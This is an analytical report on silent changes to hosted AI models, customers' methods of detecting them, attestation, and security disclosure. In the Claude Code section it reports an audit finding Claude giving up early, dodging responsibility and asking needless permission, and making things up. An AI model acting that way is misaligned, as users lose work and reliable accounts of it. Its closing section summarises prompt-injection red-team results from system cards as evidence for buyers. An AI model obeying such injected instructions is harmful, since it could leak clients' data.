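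In its status-page notice of 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said the Sonnet 4 fault had been resolved on 4 September and listed only its own products as affected. But according to the postmortem, the fix deployed on 4 September did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI until 16 September, or Bedrock until 18 September. A company that used Sonnet 4 through Bedrock could have read the notice and ruled out the provider as the cause of a problem while a small share of requests was still going to the wrong servers.

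The delay also encouraged suspicion. In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blogger wondered whether Anthropic had degraded its models on purpose to manage load and then lied about it. The blogger demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Eight days later Anthropic published many of these figures and wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

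### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes several weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect the API, but they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. The contract-review company would therefore have been affected if it had built its assistant with the SDK, but not if it called the API directly.

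On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter. The company explained the change in a dialog box in Claude Code.

When Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described the dialog on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, a user replied that they had learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived". They had lost perhaps a day putting things right. Anthropic later made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April it reversed the change. In that day's Claude Code changelog, it listed the higher default for business customers and people connecting through an API key or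 a cloud platform, but did not mention individual subscribers.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning, including why it made each edit, normally stays in the conversation. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a session resumed after an hour idle, to make resuming cheaper. The bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept working, increasingly without a record of why it was doing things, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits faster than expected.

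Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own daily use all missed this bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101.

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt instructing the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

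Anthropic keeps a detailed changelog for Claude Code, but it lists neither of the later changes. The entries for 26 March do not include the clearing of old reasoning, and those for 16 April list new effort settings for Opus 4.7 but no new word limits. The entry for version 2.1.101 has more than forty items, including fixes for keyboard shortcuts, but none covers the bug that had made Claude forgetful.

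### A customer's audit

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, provided the most detailed outside evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files, 17,871 reasoning blocks and 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing first. Laurenzo's team also ran an automatic check for moments when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission. The check found no such incidents in early March and around ten a day afterwards, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*.

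The audit had weaknesses. It covered one team's work, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out that Claude itself wrote the report. Laurenzo linked the decline to a February setting that hid the model's reasoning. Cherny replied that the setting changed only the display, and that the missing text had probably distorted the analysis of how much Claude was thinking. Without the provider's explanation, even a customer with thousands of logs could mistake a change in what the logs record for a change in how the model works.

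But Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem. Cherny acknowledged that another change might have contributed. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had set its own thinking time by default. Cherny later read five transcripts from a different user, all from sessions run at high effort, and found that the model had made things up on turns where it had done no reasoning. The postmortem does not discuss the 9 February change, so its list of three causes may be incomplete.

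It is also unclear how much quality fell. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, put the drop in code quality at 47 per cent. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic's figure of 3 per cent comes from one evaluation of one of the three changes. These figures measure different things, and a customer could not use any of them to work out how much worse its own product had become.

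The chief technology officer of a software consultancy pointed out to LeadDev that customers waited seven weeks from the first change for a full explanation. Before that explanation, Nolan writes, Anthropic first implied nothing was wrong, then said some of the changes were for users' benefit.

### What customers lost

When a model's answers get worse but its name stays the same, people tend to look for the fault in their own work. Tessl (2026), a software company's blog, quotes a Reddit user who said the quality of Claude Code's output collapsed within about a week, though they had changed nothing. Breaking tasks into smaller pieces, the usual remedy, no longer helped. Nolan reports that an engineer at the AI company Sully.ai complained of being made to question the quality of their own work.

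These people were at least watching the output. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ worried more about automated pipelines, where a drop in quality can go unnoticed until three tasks later. A product that runs a model in the background has the same problem, and its developer may first learn of it from a client.

If the law firm had found a Thai greeting in the middle of a contract review in late August 2025, it would have called the ten-person company. The company would have run the contract through the same model again and probably received a clean answer. Its records would have shown the same prompt and model name as the week before. The law firm would then have had reason to suspect the company's own software, and "we can't reproduce it" would have sounded like an excuse.

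The published complaints come mostly from people who used Claude directly, so they do not show how often clients blame the wrong firm. But consultants evidently worry about their reputations. PC Gamer quotes a Reddit user who could no longer "in good conscience" recommend Claude Code to clients. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April, restoring some of the usage the bug had consumed. The reset did not compensate them for the days they had spent debugging or for any damage to their standing with clients.

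Visible failures are easier to deal with. In 2025 a faulty update made Google Cloud's services return error messages, according to an incident report that Willison excerpted. Customers could see that a service was failing, so they did not have to wonder whether their prompts had got worse.

### Why providers said nothing

A provider may stay silent because it does not know that anything is wrong, because it considers the change minor, or because it prefers not to tell customers. A duty to disclose works differently in each case. Abraham and Bucknall's rule that providers log every component change would have had these effects if it had also covered new weights and product settings:

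| Change | What the provider knew at the time | What the rule would have given customers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The change and some testers' doubts | A date, but no warning of flattery |
| Sonnet 4 misrouting, August 2025 | Nothing about the fault | An entry for the load-balancing change on 29 August |
| Two TPU faults, August 2025 | The software changes, but not their effects | Dates to compare with odd outputs |
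| Lower default effort, March 2026 | The change and its cost in quality | Little beyond the notice Anthropic gave |
| Clearing of old reasoning, March 2026 | The intended change, but not the bug | A date and a strong clue to the forgetfulness |
| Word limits, April 2026 | The change, with no measured harm | The date and perhaps the wording |

Disclosure helps most when the provider knows about a change and thinks it minor. But the law would have to leave the provider little room for judgement. OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that its April update to GPT-4o was not "material", and Anthropic had weeks of test results to support the same conclusion about its word limits. A rule based on measured drift in a model's answers to reference prompts might also have failed to cover the GPT-4o update if those prompts, like OpenAI's own tests, did not check for flattery.

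The wording of a change can be more useful to developers than the provider's opinion of it. Anthropic saw no harm in a 100-word limit on final answers, but a developer whose product lists every risky clause in a supply agreement would have seen the danger at once. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked only that Anthropic tell users when the system prompt changes.

A disclosure duty can set a deadline for reporting a fault once the provider has confirmed it, though it can't make a provider report a fault it hasn't noticed. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug on 10 April and explained it on 23 April, perhaps because it wanted to finish investigating the other complaints first. If the law had required notice within three days of confirming a fault, customers would have known by 13 April, and those still trying to explain bad sessions from the previous two weeks could have stopped looking for the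 cause.

These three failures offer little evidence of deliberate concealment, although a provider that wants to hide a change from customers is the most obvious target for a legal duty. Some customers suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. One Hacker News commenter called lower latency a "convenient excuse" for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, especially at peak hours, but it maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim is hard to reconcile with its decision to lower the default effort, which deliberately gave up some quality for speed, although Anthropic told users and let them switch back. Claude Fable 5 is a clearer example of deliberate concealment, because Anthropic chose to hide certain limits.

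Better testing would help more than disclosure when nobody has noticed a fault. After the 2025 failures, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on its live systems. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed to reproduce what users were reporting, though this time the faults were in the product, not the servers. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. It says the 2026 fixes were possible because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

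## How customers can detect changes and how providers could prove what they serve

Customers know their own tasks better than any provider does, and some ways of detecting a change now cost almost nothing. But these methods do not show whether the product got worse, and the tests that do show it take many hours of graded work. If customers could find every important change themselves, there would be little need for a law that makes providers disclose them.

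### Regression tests on the customer's own tasks

A regression test is a fixed set of tasks that a company runs again after a change to see whether anything has got worse. The contract-review company could ask a lawyer to mark the correct answers on a set of old supply agreements, then run the agreements through the model every week and count the errors.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. The company writes measurable internal rules for the model's output, which the paper calls "production contracts", though they are not legal agreements. It groups its test prompts by type of risk and scores each group separately. If any group falls below its threshold, a "compatibility gate" holds back the new model for review. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95 per cent of its database tests, format its output correctly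 every time, and commit no security violations.

Separate scores matter because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the contract-review company tests its assistant on 900 ordinary clauses and 100 liability clauses, which lawyers care about most. A new model raises accuracy on the ordinary clauses from 94 to 96 per cent but lowers it on the liability clauses from 95 to 85. Overall accuracy still rises, from 94.1 to 94.9 per cent, although the assistant now gets three times as many liability clauses wrong.

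Chishti and colleagues tried their procedure on seven Claude models with 25 coding prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code was consistent across models, but JSON output often changed. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They take this as a sign of a silent change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could explain it just as well. They chose their thresholds by intuition and leave open how many runs a reliable verdict needs.

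Testing a new version before adopting it helps only if the company can refuse that version, and pinning a snapshot does not let it refuse changes to the provider's servers or filters. By the time a test reveals such a change, the law firm may have been relying on the altered service for days.

### How many contracts a test needs

Suppose the assistant reviews 95 per cent of documents correctly and a change lowers this to 92 per cent. Errors would rise from 50 to 80 per 1,000 documents. To detect the drop reliably, the company would have to grade about 1,050 documents before the change and as many after it.

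This figure assumes a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real drop. Those two standards give a multiplier of about 7.85, and the number of documents in each sample is roughly:

7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,050

If a lawyer needed ten minutes to grade each review, one round would take 175 hours. Few ten-person companies could afford that more than once or twice a year.

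Large drops take far fewer documents to detect, and about 75 per round would reveal a fall from 95 to 80 per cent. The company can also reduce the number it needs by running the same documents both times and comparing the results one by one. If the change broke 4 per cent of the reviews and fixed 1 per cent, about 430 documents would be enough. Software can do some of the grading, for example by checking whether the answer lists every clause the lawyer marked. Regression testing is therefore better suited to checking a planned switch to a new model, or catching a bad failure, than to searching for small losses every week.

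### The 2023 study of GPT-4

A regression test can also mislead people about what has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 when many users believed the model was getting worse. In the first, widely reported results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

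However, all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that answered "prime" every time would have scored 100 per cent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tried 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study gave no evidence of a decline in its abilities. They also objected to the coding test, which penalised the June version for adding text around its code and never checked whether the code was correct.

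Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. Even this result depends on the choice of numbers. Their composites included even numbers, which are easy to rule out as primes, while Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. The change in how the model answered is clearer. The June version no longer followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Over the same period, GPT-3.5's accuracy on this task rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

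The contract-review company could easily make the same mistake. If every contract in its test set contained an unlimited-liability clause, a model that flagged every contract would get a perfect score. The company should still take changes in behaviour seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they can break a product as thoroughly as a loss of ability, because developers build their prompts around how a model behaves.

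OpenAI offered the March and June models in this study as separate snapshots, and a customer who had pinned the March one could have kept using it until OpenAI retired it. Yet researchers still cite the study as evidence of silent updates. Chishti and colleagues, for example, write that GPT-4's coding results fell without any version change.

### Detecting a change without grading answers

A customer can also look for changes by statistically comparing samples of a model's output, without checking whether the answers are right. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from two sources and count how often answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other, the two sources probably run different models. In simulations,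 the test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting changes such as compressing the weights.

"Model Equality Testing" compared 31 endpoints, each one company's hosted copy of a Llama model, with the weights Meta had released. In summer 2024, 11 of them gave different results from those weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A customer of a closed model has no released weights to compare with, so it has to use its own earlier samples. These can show that the service has changed since they were collected, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

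Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a far cheaper approach. Along with the chosen token, some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers reveal much more than the chosen word does. The method has five steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
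2. Repeat this to collect two samples, one from an earlier period and one from a later period. The numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the server processes each request alongside others.
3. Average each token's log probability within each sample.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences. The result is the test statistic.
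5. Pool all the responses, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the statistic again. Do this many times. If random splits rarely produce a statistic as large as the real one, the service has probably changed.

Suppose the average for "The" moves from −1.2 to −1.5 and the average for "A" from −2.0 to −1.9. The differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so the statistic is 0.2. If only three of 1,000 random splits reach 0.2, chance is an unlikely explanation.

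A meaningless prompt can reveal a change because further training or compression usually alters weights throughout the model, which shifts its response to almost any prompt. In tests on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with this method, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions.

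Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they replaced the random splits with a stricter rule that flagged a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Of the other three, two were on Azure and one was at xAI. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

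These results are weak evidence about closed models in general. OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for only 37 of the 189 endpoints, so most of the changes were bound to be found on other endpoints. No Anthropic endpoints were included, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's API did not offer log probabilities in March 2025. Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

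Most customers could not use this method anyway, because only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make it more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 when customers called it through OpenRouter, but not when they used OpenAI's own API.

### A method that needs only text

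*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a method that works without log probabilities. The method looks for "border inputs", prompts where two tokens almost tie for first place. At a temperature of zero a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the calculation tip the choice one way or the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the two answers stops appearing.

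To find border inputs, a customer sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The customer then sends five of these 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, roughly a thirtieth of the cost of the closest text-only method with similar accuracy.

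The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. This match is some of the best evidence that the method works, and it exists only because Together AI disclosed the change.

The study tested mostly cheap endpoints, so it also reveals little about the leading closed models, and its method may not suit those models well. The method needs a temperature at or near zero, and the newest version of Anthropic's API no longer has a temperature setting. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token the model produced.

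### What a detected change leaves unexplained

A customer that detects a change still does not know what caused it. Chishti and colleagues list new weights, a revised safety policy, a change in the serving system and ordinary randomness as possible causes, and accept that a customer cannot tell them apart without the provider's help. The cause affects what the customer should do. The contract-review company should rerun all its tests if the provider has replaced the weights, but a quick check may be enough if the provider has only moved the model to different chips.

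A shift in the response to "x" also doesn't show whether the assistant has become worse at reading contracts. The check is most useful for deciding when to spend money on graded tests, but it can miss some changes. A filter triggered by an indemnity clause about violent injury would not be triggered by the letter "x". A setting that makes the model stop writing sooner might leave the first token unchanged but cut the last two clauses from a list.

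Faults that affect few requests are also hard to catch. In August 2025, about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. A customer who sent one probe an hour would have reached those servers about once every five days, and one odd response among more than a hundred normal ones would not have triggered the alarm.

Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could also evade these checks by recognising known test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. They also found that model equality testing did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model. There is no evidence that the leading providers evade checks, but checks that a dishonest provider can evade are a poor substitute for disclosure.

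Detecting a change in the model reveals almost nothing about safety or security. A new model might follow instructions hidden in a supply agreement more readily than the old one did, and the customer would have to test for that separately. Customers cannot check for themselves whether an intruder has broken into the provider's systems or whether the provider has kept a copy of the law firm's agreement, because no test of the output can show either.

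### Contracts that restrict testing

Customers who can test a model may not be allowed to, since six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict it through broader bans on competing products. The host Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

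Providers sometimes enforce such terms. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause on competing products, and according to press reports, benchmarking was one of Anthropic's concerns. That was a dispute between rivals, but it gives smaller customers a reason to keep their results private. Other small firms would then have to repeat the same 175 hours of grading.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, or legal protection, for good-faith benchmarking. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, notify the provider within a fixed period and have no commercial motive. The notice should come after the test, since a provider that knew in advance could treat the tester's requests differently. The ban on commercial motives is harder to defend, because paying customers have the most realistic test data and the strongest reason to look for faults. A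 rule could protect these customers while still letting providers stop rivals from copying their models.

### Why a model's identity matters

Unofficial resellers show what can happen when nobody can check which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at lower prices or in countries where the official services are not available. It found them in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

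The researchers audited 24 endpoints at three of the resellers using fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Fingerprinting is not conclusive, because it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions when the researchers tested it on endpoints they had built.

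On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. On a legal reasoning test, the resellers' versions scored at least 40 points lower than the official one. If the contract-review company bought access this way, its assistant could do legal work badly while still reporting the right model name.

But all three of those Gemini endpoints passed the fingerprint test because their answers resembled Gemini's, even though their scores had fallen sharply. The researchers could not establish why the scores had fallen. Conversely, one reseller's version of GPT-4o mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scores within two points of GPT-4o mini on a set of difficult science questions but 11 points lower on competition mathematics. A customer that tested only science questions would probably have accepted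 it. Customers need to know both which model they are using and how well it does their task.

The study shows that neither a model name in a response nor a plausible score proves much about what produced the answer. It is not evidence that OpenAI or Google substitute models in their own services, because these resellers operate without the developers' permission.

### Content hashes and hardware attestation

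A provider can start by giving each version a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files, as Replicate already does. The code changes if even a single bit of the files changes. Replicate also keeps old versions available, and Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found between a name and a model. Hashing takes very little computation, and publishing the hash does not reveal the weights, so a provider of closed models could print it in the system card beside the test results.

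A hash ties a model's name to an exact set of files, but it cannot prove which model a server ran. Customers of a closed model do not have the files, so they cannot recompute the hash. A host could return the right hash with an answer from another model, either to deceive the customer or because its routing software sent the request to the wrong machine.

Hardware attestation goes further by letting customers check which software the provider's machine has loaded. Some chips can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. When the software starts, the hardware computes a measurement of it, much like a hash, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one before sending a prompt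 over an encrypted connection. Cai and colleagues explain that the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word.

The measurement must cover both the weights and the software that serves them to prove which model is running. Cai and colleagues conclude that this requires open-source serving software and some way to distribute or check the models' hashes. Providers of closed models might refuse to publish their serving code, but an independent auditor could inspect it in private and publish the approved measurement.

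The protection appears to slow computing only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model with and without it, and total output fell by 2.9 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once and by 15 per cent when it handled one. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on newer chips with well-configured software, but 30 to 40 per cent with unadapted standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they did not measure the overhead of attestation itself or test whether the protection holds. Both studies used Nvidia chips. Anthropic also runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Google, so it would need a comparable system for each.

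The greater doubt is whether these environments are secure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that designers built them to resist attacks by software, not by someone with physical access to the machine. A provider that runs its own data centres has that access. Attestation would still make cheating much harder and catch many honest mistakes, but customers should not treat it as absolute proof.

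Attestation also shows only that the approved software is running, not that it works. If Anthropic had approved and attested the faulty token-selection software it ran on Google's chips in 2025, every check would have passed. The table compares what customers could learn in this and other situations.

| Event | Graded tests on contracts | Change detection | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reseller serves a cheaper model from the first day | Only if it reads contracts noticeably worse | Only with samples from the real model | Yes |
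| The provider compresses the weights | Only if accuracy drops noticeably | Usually | Yes |
| The provider tightens a filter | Only if a test contract triggers it | Probably not | Only if the measurement covers the filter |
| A bug in approved software spoils one answer in a hundred | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |

Mathematical proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors cite an estimate that one proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. That is too long for a law firm associate waiting for an answer about a contract clause.

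Customers cannot introduce any of these proofs alone. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted models and found that every cryptographic or hardware protection against a provider needs the provider's cooperation. It defines "service integrity" as getting answers that match the contracted model's, within a set tolerance, and being charged the published price for the tokens used. None of the seven groups of standards and regulations it compared covers this from the customer's side.

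A large bank might be able to insist on attestation when it negotiates a contract, but a ten-person company on standard terms could not. The smaller company can record the model name returned with each review and show that record to the law firm, but it cannot prove that the named model wrote the review.

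## What buyers are told about security testing, vulnerabilities and breaches

Before a law firm buys the contract-review assistant, it will probably send the ten-person company a security questionnaire. Some questions are about the provider as a company, such as who can reach its systems and which subcontractors it uses, and providers answer these with audit reports and certificates. Others are about the model, such as whether text hidden in a contract can take control of it, and providers answer these mostly with system cards. A provider can do well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

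### What a company audit covers

American businesses commonly ask their suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date. Buyers should ask for a Type 2 report, because the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months and lists any failures.

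ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for management systems, the policies and routines a company uses to handle a particular kind of risk. ISO 27001 covers information security, and ISO 42001, published in December 2023, covers the development and use of AI. Certification bodies issue certificates for three years and check certified companies every year.

| Document | What it shows | Who usually sees it |
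|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accounting firm tested the company's controls over several months | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a working system for managing information security | Anyone, though the list of controls often stays private |
| ISO 42001 certificate | The company has a working system for managing the risks of its AI | Anyone |
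| Penetration-test summary | Hired testers tried to break into certain systems and reported what they found | Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| List of subcontractors | Which other companies handle customers' data | Usually anyone |

In January 2025, Anthropic announced its certificate for ISO 42001, which requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems and make people responsible for them. The standard sets no limit on how often hidden instructions may succeed against a model, so two certified providers can sell models with very different weaknesses.

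A clean SOC 2 report gives buyers just as little information about the model. The auditor might check that departing employees lose their accounts promptly and that someone approves each software change. Anthropic could have passed both checks in August 2025 while its servers were returning faulty answers. Every control on the auditor's list may also work when the associate uploads a supply agreement and the model follows an instruction hidden in it, since nobody has broken into anything.

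Audit reports are still worth reading, since customers cannot test the provider's own defences. But a SOC 2 report can leave out subcontractors' controls, and a certificate may cover only some of a provider's products. The contract-review company should check whether the audit covers the API it calls, how recent the audit period is, and what failures the auditor found, none of which it can learn from a badge on the provider's website.

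System cards now also include some information about company security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company encrypts saved copies of the model and restricts access to them. These are OpenAI's own statements, and a buyer would need an auditor's report to know whether the controls work.

### Prompt injection results in system cards

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely to ever be fully solved, as Fortune (2025) reported. Buyers therefore need to know how often attacks succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 was published on 1 September, two days before OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. The attacks are designed to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money.

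| Model and test | What the rate counts | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not reported | Gray Swan |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older automated attacker | Share of all attempts, 200 per scenario | 9.26% | 2.05% | Gray Swan's software |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger automated attacker | Share of all attempts, 200 per scenario | 56.87% | 12.80% | Gray Swan's software |
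| Fable 5.1, operating a computer | Share of all attempts, 200 per scenario | 0.07% | 0.07% | Gray Swan's software |
| Fable 5.1, browsing the web | Share of all attempts, 10 per scenario | 2.64% | 0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | Not reported | 8.5% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden instructions | Average failure per query | 0.21%, safeguards not specified | Not reported separately | OpenAI |

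Gemini customers can find a comparable figure in a competitor's document. Anthropic reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2 per cent of the time. This was the lowest rate for any other company's model in Anthropic's comparison, which did not include Astra. In Google's own paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that defences which worked against fixed attacks did much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

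These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was reviewing another card with its own section on prompt injection. If a company answered the law firm's questionnaire in early September and then moved to the newer model, it could have been citing the wrong card by mid-November.

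### Why the success rates are hard to compare

A buyer could conclude from the table that Fable 5.1 is almost immune to attack or badly exposed, depending on the row. In coding tasks, Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 0.3 per cent of the time, while the strongest version of its automated attacker, Shade, succeeded on more than half of its individual attempts. Much of the difference comes from the attacker. The benchmark replays 1,804 fixed attacks that people devised in Gray Swan's competitions, whereas Shade practises on the same 40 coding scenarios it is later scored on.

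Anthropic regards the second result as a stress test, since real attackers rarely know the details of their target and risk being caught each time they try. But it warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The risk to a law firm is probably between 0.3 and 57 per cent, a range too wide to be very useful.

The number of attempts matters too. If every attempt had the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

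1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Single attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time in Gray Swan's benchmark. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 15 of them would succeed at least once 5.8 per cent of the time. The measured figure was 4.8 per cent. The gap can be much larger. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. If those attempts were independent, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed well before the 200th, but the measured rate at that point was 78.6 per cent. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated failures tend to cluster. Buyers therefore can't work out the success rate for repeated attempts from the rate for one, and providers need to publish both.

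A weakness can also be widespread even when few attempts succeed. The older version of Shade succeeded on 9.26 per cent of its attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding, but at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With its strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in 110 browser scenarios, but if those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

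Downstream developers also may not know which safeguards apply to their requests. Anthropic's safeguards include probes that inspect outside material before the model acts on it, and according to the card, these run across many of Anthropic's products. The contract-review company uses the API, so it would have to ask whether the probes cover its requests too. Until it gets an answer, it should rely on the figures measured without the probes.

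A different model from the one named on the card may answer a request. When one of Anthropic's filters detects a possible cybersecurity request, it can hand the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests that received a valid response. Attackers succeeded on 9.77 per cent of those, but on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In June, VentureBeat had reported a similar rate of 7.03 per cent for Opus 4.8 on its own. Contract review should trigger the filter less often, since fewer than 10 per cent of requests were handed over in the benchmark's tasks with ordinary software tools. Still, a customer needs to know how often another model will answer to judge its own risk.

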